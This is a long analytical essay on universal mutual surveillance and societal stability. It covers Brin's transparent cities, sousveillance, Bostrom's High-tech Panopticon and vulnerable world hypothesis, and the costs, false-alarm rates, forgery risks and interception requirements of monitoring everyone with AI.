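# Universal mutual surveillance and the stability of societies with superintelligent AI

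## What universal mutual surveillance is and what stability would mean

Universal mutual surveillance is an arrangement in which everyone can observe everyone else, including rulers and police. Writers have discussed versions of it since the 1990s, at first as a response to cheap cameras. People worried about catastrophes later took up the idea because a society in which nobody can act unseen might stop both a lone attacker with a deadly weapon and a would-be dictator. Advanced AI makes the idea more practical because machines can interpret far more recordings than any human workforce. Being able to build such a society would not guarantee that it remained stable.

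The best-known picture of universal mutual surveillance comes from the American physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin. *The Challenge of an Open Society* describes two imaginary cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamppost and rooftop, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any resident can call up any camera on a wristwatch. A woman walking home late can check the next corner, and a parent can find a child who has wandered off. There are also cameras inside police headquarters, so anyone can watch a booking or the camera control room. An officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter in this city follows the rules carefully, since any number of strangers may be watching.

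In the police-run city, surveillance is one-way, so the people who are watched cannot watch the watchers. The open city has what Brin (1998), in *The Transparent Society*, calls "reciprocal transparency", which means that anyone who can see others must be equally visible to them. The two cities are described in the book's opening chapter, much of which first appeared as an article in *Wired* in December 1996.

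Brin thinks an unwatched city is no longer an option, and he does not argue that a watched one is better. He predicts that cameras will keep getting smaller and cheaper, that the rich and the police will have them whatever the law says, and that privacy laws will mostly drive them out of sight. Residents of the police-run city may even believe officials who say the cameras came down a year or two ago. The case for reciprocity therefore depends on a forecast, and a reader who thinks law can keep cameras scarce has no reason yet to choose either of his watched cities.

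Homes in Brin's open city are private, and the law bars cameras from some other indoor places. That is a large exemption if the worry is somebody growing a virus in a basement. Universal mutual surveillance in the strict sense has no such exemption, so it goes well beyond what Brin proposed. Brin also leaves open whether convicted felons should have access to the cameras and whether anyone may use software to search for one face in a crowd. He concedes that a transparent society could take terrible forms, and that under some conditions secrecy may be the weaker party's only hope.

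In a 2016 blog post, Brin matched the cities to real places. He compared the police-run city to Singapore, which was installing sensors and cameras across the island and needed no court approval to use the data for law enforcement. He compared the open city to Estonia, where the state keeps health, tax and benefits records in a single system but tells citizens whenever an official opens their file, and the official must explain why if asked. Estonia matches the open city only loosely. Citizens can hold officials to account for opening their files, but they cannot read the files of those officials or of their neighbours, so the system falls well short of letting everyone watch everyone.

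### From the panopticon to sousveillance

The standard image of one-way surveillance comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a set of letters written in 1786–87 and published in 1791. Bentham proposed a building that would let a few inspectors control many inmates, with the cells around the circumference and the inspectors in the centre, behind blinds. In a description reproduced in *The Panopticon*, he called the intended effect a "sentiment of a sort of omnipresence". The inspectors need not watch all the time, because prisoners who cannot tell whether anyone is watching have to behave as if someone were. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later argued that such prisoners end up enforcing the rules on themselves. The blinds make the surveillance one-way, since without them the prisoners could see when the inspectors were not watching.

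*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) aims to invert the panopticon by having ordinary people do the recording, especially of those in authority. The word combines the French for "below" and "to watch". Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, had spent decades building and wearing computers with cameras in them. In 2001, he and his students tested the idea in five public performances in the shopping district of a large Canadian city. Passers-by mostly accepted being filmed by other ordinary people, but shop staff and guards generally objected, especially in the places that had the most cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery stores. They relented when the wearer could plausibly say that an employer required the camera or that it would not come off.

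These were as much street theatre as experiments, carried out in one city with no attempt at a controlled comparison, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it bears on how reciprocity might fail. The people who did the watching resisted being watched, though often no posted rule barred customers from taking pictures. They gave way more readily to a claim of higher authority than to a claim of equal right.

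*Sousveillance* (Mann, 2004) defines coveillance, a term the 2003 paper had already used, as peers watching peers, and equiveillance as the balance between surveillance from above and sousveillance from below. The definition of equiveillance gives no unit for comparing the two sides, and it is hard to think of one. If a city had ten thousand police cameras and a million residents with phones, nobody could tell from those numbers which side had the advantage. Mann expected sousveillance to make a large city work more like a small town, including in its gossip.

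Mann and colleagues warn that if everybody records everybody, the result may "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure" rather than liberate anyone. They reason that a person who wears a camera all day has accepted constant monitoring as normal and adds to the data that powerful organisations can collect.

### The end state and three open questions

Brin and Mann wrote mainly about choices their readers would soon face. An essay on the online forum LessWrong instead starts with a society that is already fully transparent. It borrows Brin's title, *The Transparent Society*, and adds the subtitle "A radical transformation that we should probably undergo". According to a note from May 2020, the essay is about whether such a society would be good or stable, not how to reach it or what could go wrong on the way.

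Ignoring how a society would reach universal mutual surveillance makes the question manageable, but it leaves out what many readers will think of first. One commenter expected any real attempt to stop "exactly halfway", with ordinary lives open to all and the people at the top still keeping their privacy for reasons of national security. The reply was that a half-built version is not the proposal and that society should roll it back completely. That is fair as a definition but weak as a plan, because the people who gained from the half-built version would be in a position to block the rollback.

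The essay argues for transparency mainly as a means of survival. If somebody discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common laboratory equipment, other biotech workers in a transparent society could see who had read about the method, who kept copies, who seemed unusually moody, and who had gone to the lab at three in the morning to begin. The essay claims this could work even if every government failed to recognise the threat. It lists less crime, more trustworthy politicians and easier trade as secondary benefits.

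Against these the essay sets three questions that it does not claim to have answered.

1. **Could a transparent society settle into a lasting and destructive monoculture?** If a dominant group can see the smallest transgression, it can punish the smallest transgression, and then nobody can contest its power. The essay's counterargument is that transparency would also put human oddity on display: there would be heretics everywhere, and only complete totalitarianism could silence them all. That assumes people go on voicing odd opinions when everybody can hear them.
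2. **Could an open society survive war or sabotage by a closed one?** The essay compares this to a game of chess in which your opponent sees all your pieces and you see only some of theirs. A society with high trust and good information might be able to build more pieces and win anyway. The essay supposes a wealth advantage of about ten to one and suggests wargames to find out whether that would be enough. The ratio is a stipulation, and nothing in the essay shows that openness would make a country ten times richer.
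3. **What would a good legal system look like if the authorities enforced every law every time?** Legislators wrote existing laws for a world in which police miss most offences and overlook others, particularly inside the home. Brin quotes the cartoonist Scott Adams's joke on this point: once the police can solve every crime, it will turn out that the whole population are criminals, the police among them.

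### What "mutual" can equalise

Much of the disagreement about transparency arises because "mutual" can mean that people are equally visible, have equal access to the recordings, are equally able to interpret them, or are equally able to act on them. A society can have any one of these kinds of equality without the others.

Equality in being seen means that no person or room is exempt. It fails if a minister's office has no camera, or if a police officer's body camera stops working when it is needed. Residents are equally visible in both of Brin's cities, but the cities differ in equality of access, meaning who may look at the pictures. A shop that films its customers and forbids them to film back lacks both kinds of equality.

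The ability to interpret recordings is harder to share equally than access to them. Brin counted over 300,000 cameras in Britain in 1998. Watching everything they recorded in a day would have taken 900,000 people working eight-hour shifts, each watching one screen. With the same access, a resident with a wristwatch can look round one corner, while an organisation with good software can follow everybody at once and search years of recordings for a pattern. The LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society* partly concedes this difficulty. It says open data would give the public as much surveillance capacity as Google, but people may still have to worry if large companies can analyse the data better.

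Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In late 2026, many people at the leading AI companies talk as if it were years away, while many of their critics think it is decades away. Interpreting camera feeds in bulk takes much less than superintelligence, so the surveillance could arrive well before it. But if one party had a superintelligent system and everyone else had ordinary software, equal access to the footage would mean very little, because only that party would understand what it showed, including the others' plans.

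People also differ in their ability to act on what they see. A commenter on the essay asks how much it helps to watch the police "when they still have all the guns". In 1991 a Los Angeles resident, George Holliday, videotaped police officers beating a driver, Rodney King. Mann and colleagues treat the tape as the best-known case of sousveillance. It led to a state trial of the officers that ended without a conviction, but a federal court later convicted two of them. The outcome depended on which institution used the tape. Schneier (2008), in *Privacy and Power*, makes the general objection that equal exposure does not make unequal parties equal.

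### What "stability" can mean

A society can be stable against one danger and wide open to another, so it matters which danger an argument is about.

The first threat is destructive individuals, people who would kill millions if technology made it easy. They motivate the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology will probably devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Making surveillance mutual adds little protection against them. A police force that saw everything could stop the virus-maker as well as a crowd of colleagues could, so Brin's police-run city may be as safe from this threat as the open one. The advantage of mutual surveillance is that other people are also watching if the authorities are slow or wrong about where to look.

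The argument that mutual surveillance would protect against a seizure of power rests almost entirely on reciprocity. Whoever captures police headquarters in the police-run city gains a complete view of every opponent, whereas plotters in the open city have to work in view of everyone. This openness protects only against plots that need secrecy. A faction with enough force, or with much better AI than anyone else, could seize power in full view, so this kind of stability depends on how evenly a society shares the abilities to interpret what surveillance shows and to act on it.

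Openness within a country does not settle whether it will go to war with other countries. If rivals can inspect a state, it can prove to them that it is not preparing an attack, which the LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society* counts as a real advantage. But inspection also lets them see where its weapons are. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rival is also open and on what a surprise attack could destroy.

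People may not want a society that is stable against all change. A regime that nobody can remove is stable, but it could be very bad. When a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change, this is usually called lock-in. Brin holds that criticism is the only known antidote to error, and a partial one, which is a reason to keep laws, leaders and values open to revision even in a society that is safe from attack, coups and war. Surveillance makes this hard, because a system that can catch someone planning to make a virus can also catch people planning an illegal strike or a banned newspaper. Letting everyone see the images does not by itself protect these people.

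## How machines would watch everyone, and where such a system fails

A system that watched everyone would have to record what people do, store the recordings, interpret them and send somebody when something looks wrong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes such a system most fully. Bostrom calls it the "High-tech Panopticon". It is a one-way design, and he gave its parts Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use it.

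### From the sensor to the police

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where software identifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If a wearer starts mixing chemicals in a garage and the activity looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a monitoring station, a large office complex that operates around the clock. There, a "freedom officer" watches the feed on several screens and can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. An arrest may follow if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

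Bostrom adds some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Ordinary wearers have no way to check that any of these protections are working.

The vignette leaves open how long the cloud keeps what it receives. A system that deletes everything immediately can catch only what it recognises at the time, while an archive lets investigators go back after they learn that some innocent-looking activity was dangerous. At one megabit per second, a low rate for video, each wearer would produce about four terabytes a year. A written log with one line of text a minute would take up roughly 60 megabytes per person per year. A laptop could therefore hold a year of logs for several thousand people, which would make them easy to search but also easy to steal.

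Suppose every citizen could query the archive, much as residents of Brin's open city can view the footage from any camera. The tags and software could stay the same, but a warning would no longer have to go through a monitoring station. A neighbour running a different program might notice the garage before the officer did, or point out that the officer had ignored it. Officers wear tags too, so the public could check how they handled each alert.

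Some of Bostrom's protections would not work if citizens could search the archive. Hiding faces would prevent citizens from identifying an officer who mistreated a prisoner, but showing them would let a violent man find out where his former wife lives. The archive could log every search and notify the person searched for, but she would get the notice after he had her address.

### What it would cost

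Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not say which measure of GDP he means, and in 2019 the claim was true for only one of the two common ones. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $87 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better guide for cameras, chips and data centres, which cost much the same everywhere. By 2026 the distinction hardly matters, because monitoring 8.3 billion people at $140 each would cost $1.16 trillion, just under 1 per cent of world output even at market rates.

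It is less clear that $140 would be enough. Over a year of continuous recording, it comes to 1.6 cents an hour to cover the tag, the data connection, storage, interpretation and staff. AI companies charge for interpretation by the token, a small unit of text or image. If a model looked at one frame a second and each frame took 250 tokens, it would use nearly eight billion tokens per person per year. In 2025 the cheapest commercial models able to read video already cost ten cents per million tokens. At that price, interpretation alone would cost about $790 per person per year, or $6.5 trillion for the whole world, which is around 5 per cent of output.

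A simple detector in the tag could cut this cost by discarding footage of the wearer sleeping or sitting still. If it discarded nine frames in ten, the bill would fall to $79. But the saving depends on the detector correctly identifying uneventful frames, and a careful attacker would try to make their activity look uneventful. Bostrom's figure is therefore plausible for a system that examines most of life superficially, but at these prices it is too low by a factor of five or more for one that examines everything closely.

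Bostrom also argues that the system would pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He says this holds only "if the system works as advertised". The savings would mostly go to countries that now spend heavily on these services. In the poorest countries, $140 is a substantial part of what a person produces in a year.

### Deducing what no sensor recorded

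A camera's usefulness depends on what viewers can conclude from its pictures, and AI is quickly letting them conclude more. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on LessWrong, separates three effects of cheap machine intelligence: people record more, process more of what they record, and interpret it in more sophisticated ways. Processing more changes what counts as a reasonable search. An investigator who has to read phone records by hand has reason to read only those of a few suspects, but if a language model can read them for pennies, it may make sense to search the records of a hundred times as many people.

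The third effect is inference, or working out facts that no sensor captured directly. An ordinary camera can measure a person's heart rate because the face flushes and pales very slightly with each pulse, and changes in heart rate give some indication of what the person is feeling. Writing style can identify an author. A commenter on the essay cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could reliably name her as the writer of text she had never published. Another commenter notes that having a language model paraphrase the text first is an easy defence.

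Often anyone with enough patience can make the inference. One commenter describes a university game in which players had to "assassinate" one another with toy weapons. He learned his target's name at nine in the morning. He found her subject on her Facebook page, saw from the subject's timetable that a compulsory lecture was under way, and was waiting when she came out at ten. Another player had used the same method to score a kill even sooner. He found her although no one had recorded where she was, and AI could put that much effort into finding everyone at once.

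The obvious compromise of exempting some places or facts from surveillance is weak, because what is exempted can be inferred from what is still recorded. Brin's open city keeps cameras out of homes, but the street cameras still show who went in, what they carried and how long they stayed. Forbidding a system to record a sensitive fact doesn't help much either. The essay, by a former data scientist, describes how several permitted pieces of information can combine into a close proxy for a person's race, even though none of them is about race.

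Inferences can also be wrong, and accuracy figures can hide how often. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which a neural network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs correctly about 80 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people. Critics replied that the program was largely relying on hairstyles and other choices of presentation. The essay also notes that half the people in the photographs were gay, a much higher share than in the general population. If one person in twenty is gay and the program is right 80 per cent of the time about both groups, in a crowd of 1,000 it will pick out 40 of the 50 gay people and 190 of the 950 straight ones, so more than four in five of the people it picks will be straight.

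### What deployed systems achieve

London has some of the best-documented AI surveillance in use. Police put up cameras that compare each passing face with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide what to do. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The system wrongly flagged ten people, a false-alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

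The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which objected that most of the people the system flagged that year were not wanted for arrest and that eight of the ten false alerts were of black people. The Metropolitan Police answered that ten cases are too few to show a bias. That is statistically fair, but ten cases are also too few to rule out bias, and the force relies on separate laboratory tests to do that. The group and a man whom the cameras had misidentified in February 2024 took the force to court and lost. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports a total of more than 2,100 arrests using the technology since the start of 2024.

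Results vary widely from place to place. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). A £320,000 trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Yet the rail system made only one false match, so its false-match rate was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's. A system can make very few false matches and still catch nobody if the people on its list do not walk past or if it fails to recognise them. The rail trial cost about 64 pence per face. At that price, $140 per person would pay for fewer than 200 scans a year, though a permanent system would surely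 cost less per scan.

London's system is far more limited than the High-tech Panopticon. It looks for people on a list and doesn't judge what they are doing. In one case that the force counts as a success, cameras in Lewisham recognised a registered sex offender, but it was officers who then found that he was using a private browsing application, which a court had forbidden. He went to prison. The system also keeps no general archive, since it immediately deletes the face data of anyone who is not on the list.

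The evidence on ordinary cameras is older and much larger. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of evaluations and found that cameras were associated with a modest but significant fall in crime, about 13 per cent overall compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks. Schemes in which staff actively monitored the pictures were more effective than those that only recorded, as were schemes that combined cameras with other measures rather than using cameras alone. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) found no newer review of the same kind.

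The result for active monitoring is encouraging for AI surveillance, because software could in effect act as an attentive operator behind every camera. But the operators in those studies were people, and none of the schemes covered a whole society. In these studies, a camera succeeds if it makes a thief choose another car park. That kind of success would help little against the people Bostrom worries about most, who would act even if they were certain to be caught.

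### False alarms

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy means of mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000 plotters. A system that screened everybody once, caught every plotter and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about eight million innocents, or 1,000 for each plotter. A person it flagged would therefore almost certainly be innocent.

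Bostrom supposes that after an attack had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also imagines governments locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. With a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, each flagged person has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter, which misses both of these harsh standards by a factor of ten.

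The error rate also needs a unit of time. If the system judges everyone afresh each day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people each time, it produces eight million false alarms a day. If each day's errors were independent, nearly a third of all innocent people would be flagged at least once within a year. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 170,000 officers a day worldwide, far fewer than the 900,000 people whom Brin's Britain of 1998 would have needed to watch its cameras. The error rate would therefore not make the system unworkable if an alarm led only to a second look, but it would be disastrous if an alarm led straight to an arrest.

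Reviewing alarms before police act on them spares most of the innocent people flagged, but it also lets more plotters escape. Suppose the reviewers wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the innocent people flagged in a single screening. That leaves 80,000 innocent people under suspicion, or about ten per plotter. But if the software catches only 90 per cent of the 8,000 plotters and the reviewers recognise only 90 per cent of those, 1,520 get through, compared with 800 if police had acted on every alarm. This calculation is also optimistic, because it depends on the reviewers' mistakes being unrelated to the software's. If the software mistakes a chemistry student for a poisoner, the reviewer may too, since both see the same footage.

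London's error rate of 0.0003 per cent is for matching a face against a photograph that police already hold, and somebody planning a first crime is not on any list. No comparable figure exists for recognising an intention. The London rate would be a great improvement if it did apply to intentions, since checking everyone in the world once would flag about 24,000 innocent people, or three per plotter. A superintelligent system would presumably make fewer mistakes, but if a plotter and a hobbyist behave identically until the last day, no system could tell them apart from the recordings before then.

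In a note, Bostrom sketches a more democratic way to review alarms. The system removes identifying details from a suspicious video and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who must watch it and vote. If at least ten vote to investigate, the authorities receive the full version. With eight million alarms a day, each person in the world would have to judge a video about every ten days. How well this works depends heavily on how suspicious people are, and a frightened public would send almost every video to the police. If each citizen has a 5 per cent chance of voting to investigate an innocent person, and they judge independently, about 3 per cent of innocent videos go forward. That share rises to 55 per cent if the chance is 10 per cent, and to nearly 95 per cent if it is 15 per cent.

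A fully open archive would have no fixed threshold for flagging people, because anyone could run a detector on their neighbours and publish the results. Everyone could also see whom the official system had flagged. Even if officers cleared an innocent person in ten minutes, the neighbours might remain suspicious for longer.

### Forged recordings and gaps in coverage

Recordings are good evidence only while they are hard to fake, and AI has made faking them much easier. A forger could make a recording that shows a rival at the scene of a crime. A plotter could fool the software by holding a screen that shows an empty kitchen in front of a tag's camera. A guilty person could also dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery.

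The usual defence is a digital signature. The camera uses a secret key to compute a code from each recording, and the code stops matching if anyone later changes the file. A matching code shows that the file came from a particular device and has not been altered since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen will sign that recording too. Anyone who extracts the key can also sign any file.

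Universal coverage protects against forged recordings better than signatures alone. Fake footage of two people meeting in a café has to agree with the street cameras outside, the tags of the other customers and the recordings of wherever the two people really were. This protection works only if different parties hold the records. If one agency keeps the entire archive, an insider with a good video model could alter all the recordings so that they still agree. An open archive reduces this risk because citizens can keep their own copies and notice if the official version changes.

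Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. A system that missed 1 per cent of humanity would miss 80 million people, and plotters would look for ways to be among them. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would be an unacceptable danger to the rest. His cheaper alternative, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, has the same weakness as London's watchlist.

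Openness makes some gaps easier to exploit. London's police put up signs wherever they use facial recognition, which is fair to the public but also helps wanted people avoid those streets. With an open archive, a plotter could look up which rooms the cameras cover. If the detection software were also public, the plotter could practice against it until nothing set off an alarm. Keeping the software secret would prevent this, but then citizens could not check whom it was set to look for.

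### Theft of the archive

An archive of everyone's life would be very valuable to thieves, and AI has made breaking into computer networks cheaper. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on tests in a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke in without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

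The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A national archive would presumably have better protection than a company network. But it would also attract attackers with far more than $168 to spend, and foreign intelligence services would use models with the safeguards off.

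In a one-way system, anyone who steals the archive becomes a second watcher whom nobody can see. A foreign government with a copy could blackmail officials, track down dissidents abroad and learn the habits of every soldier. The victims could not repair the damage, because they cannot change a record of the last ten years of their lives the way they would change a stolen password.

Opening the archive to the public removes much of the reason to steal it, but only because the same foreign government can now read it legally. Some secrets would remain, such as the keys with which cameras sign their recordings and any faces or homes that the public version hides. An intruder who could change the archive would be more dangerous than one who could only read it. An intruder who deleted an hour of video from one laboratory, for instance, could hide a plotter from both the police and the public. Independent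 copies would help expose the deletion, but each copy would give thieves another place to find whatever the public version hides. A system could partly avoid this dilemma by answering particular questions from encrypted recordings without revealing the rest.

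## Stopping individuals who could kill millions

A surveillance system can miss a few thieves and still be worth having, but if each person it missed could destroy a city, even a very low failure rate might be too high. Bostrom's security argument for universal monitoring depends on this difference. He supposes that technology might one day give almost anyone such power, and he asks what measures would be enough to protect a society.

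### If nuclear bombs were easy to make

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

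He then considers what Szilard and the US government could have done. They might have banned nuclear physics research, but they could not have told the public why. Physicists shut out of their field would have speculated about the reason, and some who guessed it would have told colleagues to show that they knew. Scientists in other countries would have found the method independently. Confiscating the ingredients would have been no easier, because a modern economy needs metal and glass is everywhere. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have turned to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in his pessimistic one factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

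His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that some actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

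Deterrence, the usual answer to crime, fails against the apocalyptic residual because the threat of prison does not stop someone who expects to die in the attack or does not care about being caught. Identifying the attacker afterwards would be too late to save the victims, so the police would have to stop the attack during its preparation. Whether they could depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is and whether it looks different from things that people should be free to do. Bostrom adds that the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anybody might use it to kill huge numbers of people. Since a surveillance system would take years to build, it would have to be in place before anyone knew which attacks it needed to stop.

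Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against such a system, though people often read him as recommending it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if some inventions would give ordinary people this kind of power, only extremely effective preventive policing could protect civilization against all of them. How much this matters depends on how likely such inventions are.

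Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple and inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks that scientists will probably find one if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, but he gives no detailed argument. He suspects that people's opinions on the matter depend largely on their training, since physicists and chemists have seen simple materials do astonishing things and economists mostly have not. He also points out that the most convincing evidence for a recipe for ruin would be the recipe itself. Sceptics can therefore reasonably ask for proof, even though anyone who had it could reasonably refuse to share it.

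### How reliable the system would have to be

At Bostrom's figure of one person in a million, the apocalyptic residual has 8,000 members. Suppose that each makes one attempt, that a single success would be a catastrophe, and that the police stop each attempt independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of stopping all of them is then *p*^8000. For that chance to be 90 per cent, *p* must be about 0.999987, which means the police can have only about a one in 76,000 chance of missing any given attempt.

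| Share of attempts stopped | Expected number of successful attacks | Chance that no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9987% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

No police force comes near this interception rate, and a system tuned to miss almost nobody would also raise many more false alarms. But lasting protection is only slightly harder to achieve than protection against the first 8,000. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at one in a million the residual would gain roughly 130 people a year. Including the first 8,000, there would be about 21,000 attempts over a century, and a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all would require an interception rate of 99.9995 per cent.

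The share of attacks that must be stopped is much lower if each attack does less damage. Bostrom notes that a technology can devastate civilization either by making moderate harm extremely easy or by making extreme harm moderately easy. If each successful attacker killed a million people, 1,200 would have to succeed to reach his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. Stopping 85 per cent of 8,000 attempts would just hold the toll to that level, which is still 1.2 billion deaths. The figure of 99.9987 per cent applies to something like an engineered pandemic, where one release could kill billions.

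The least realistic assumption is that attempts succeed or fail independently. Attackers would learn from one another, and a detector that failed to recognise a method once would probably fail again. A system might have a 99 per cent chance of recognising a certain method every time and a 1 per cent chance of never recognising it. On average it would stop 99 per cent of attempts, which looks hopeless in the table, yet it would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. An average interception rate is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows whether the failures would come singly or together.

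Some critics think that one in a million is much too high. They argue that most terrorists have specific goals, so a government can bargain with them or frustrate them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they tend to be isolated and not very competent. The critics add that hardly anyone does terrible things even though it already seems possible. The best-known counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult shows that such groups do form, although it found mass killing hard to carry out. Because mass killing has been so difficult, the small number of attempts is weak evidence about how many people would try if it were easy.

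Bostrom supports his figure with possible motives, such as hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity, but not with data. His argument depends little on the exact number. If only one person in a billion were undeterrable, there would be eight such people in the world, and the police would still have to stop 98.7 per cent of attempts. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization, and a factor of two is a small part of a range that wide. If the uncertainty covers between three and six powers of ten, and each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

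Surveillance might also enlarge the residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, expanding surveillance could produce more attackers, whose attacks would justify more surveillance. Ćirković's main evidence is the novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. If monitoring doubled the residual to two in a million, the required interception rate would rise only from 99.9987 to 99.9993 per cent, but at any given rate twice as many attacks would succeed.

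### Colleagues as watchers

All of this assumes that the police know what to look for. In the virus example from the LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society*, biotech workers watch one another instead, so survival doesn't depend on a special law or an alert government.

This idea is attractive because a plot would succeed only if several people missed it. If five colleagues each had an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing a plot, all five would miss only one plot in 100,000. That just meets the standard of 99.9987 per cent, and none of the five has to be exceptional. But real colleagues are not independent. They have the same training and the same idea of what normal work looks like, and each may assume that somebody else is paying attention. An amateur working in a garage has no colleagues, and although strangers could watch the garage, few of them would understand what they saw.

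Open-source software shows that dangerous flaws can go unnoticed even when everyone is free to look for them. Anyone may read its code, and many skilled people have reasons to check it for mistakes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model made by Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that every human reviewer and automated test had missed for 16 years. Somebody may have found these flaws earlier and kept quiet, but if so, openness did not reveal that either.

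AI watchers could supply much of the missing attention. A thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen further findings, but people then had to check them, and there were not enough reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and could manually review only about 6,000. Software could likewise watch every bench in a laboratory at once, but somebody would still have to decide whether a strange procedure justified locking a scientist out of the building.

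The watchers also need time. If colleagues have a 10 per cent chance of recognising a plot on each day of preparation, they will catch 96 per cent of plots that take a month but only 27 per cent of those that take three days. To catch 99.9987 per cent, they would need 107 days, or 17 if the daily chance were 50 per cent. Peer monitoring therefore works best against slow projects that involve several people, which are the most likely to be discovered in any case. In the essay's example, the plotter starts work at three in the morning, when most colleagues are asleep. An automatic alarm could wake them, but they would have to get to the laboratory and stop an armed or infected person, and most would reasonably call the police instead.

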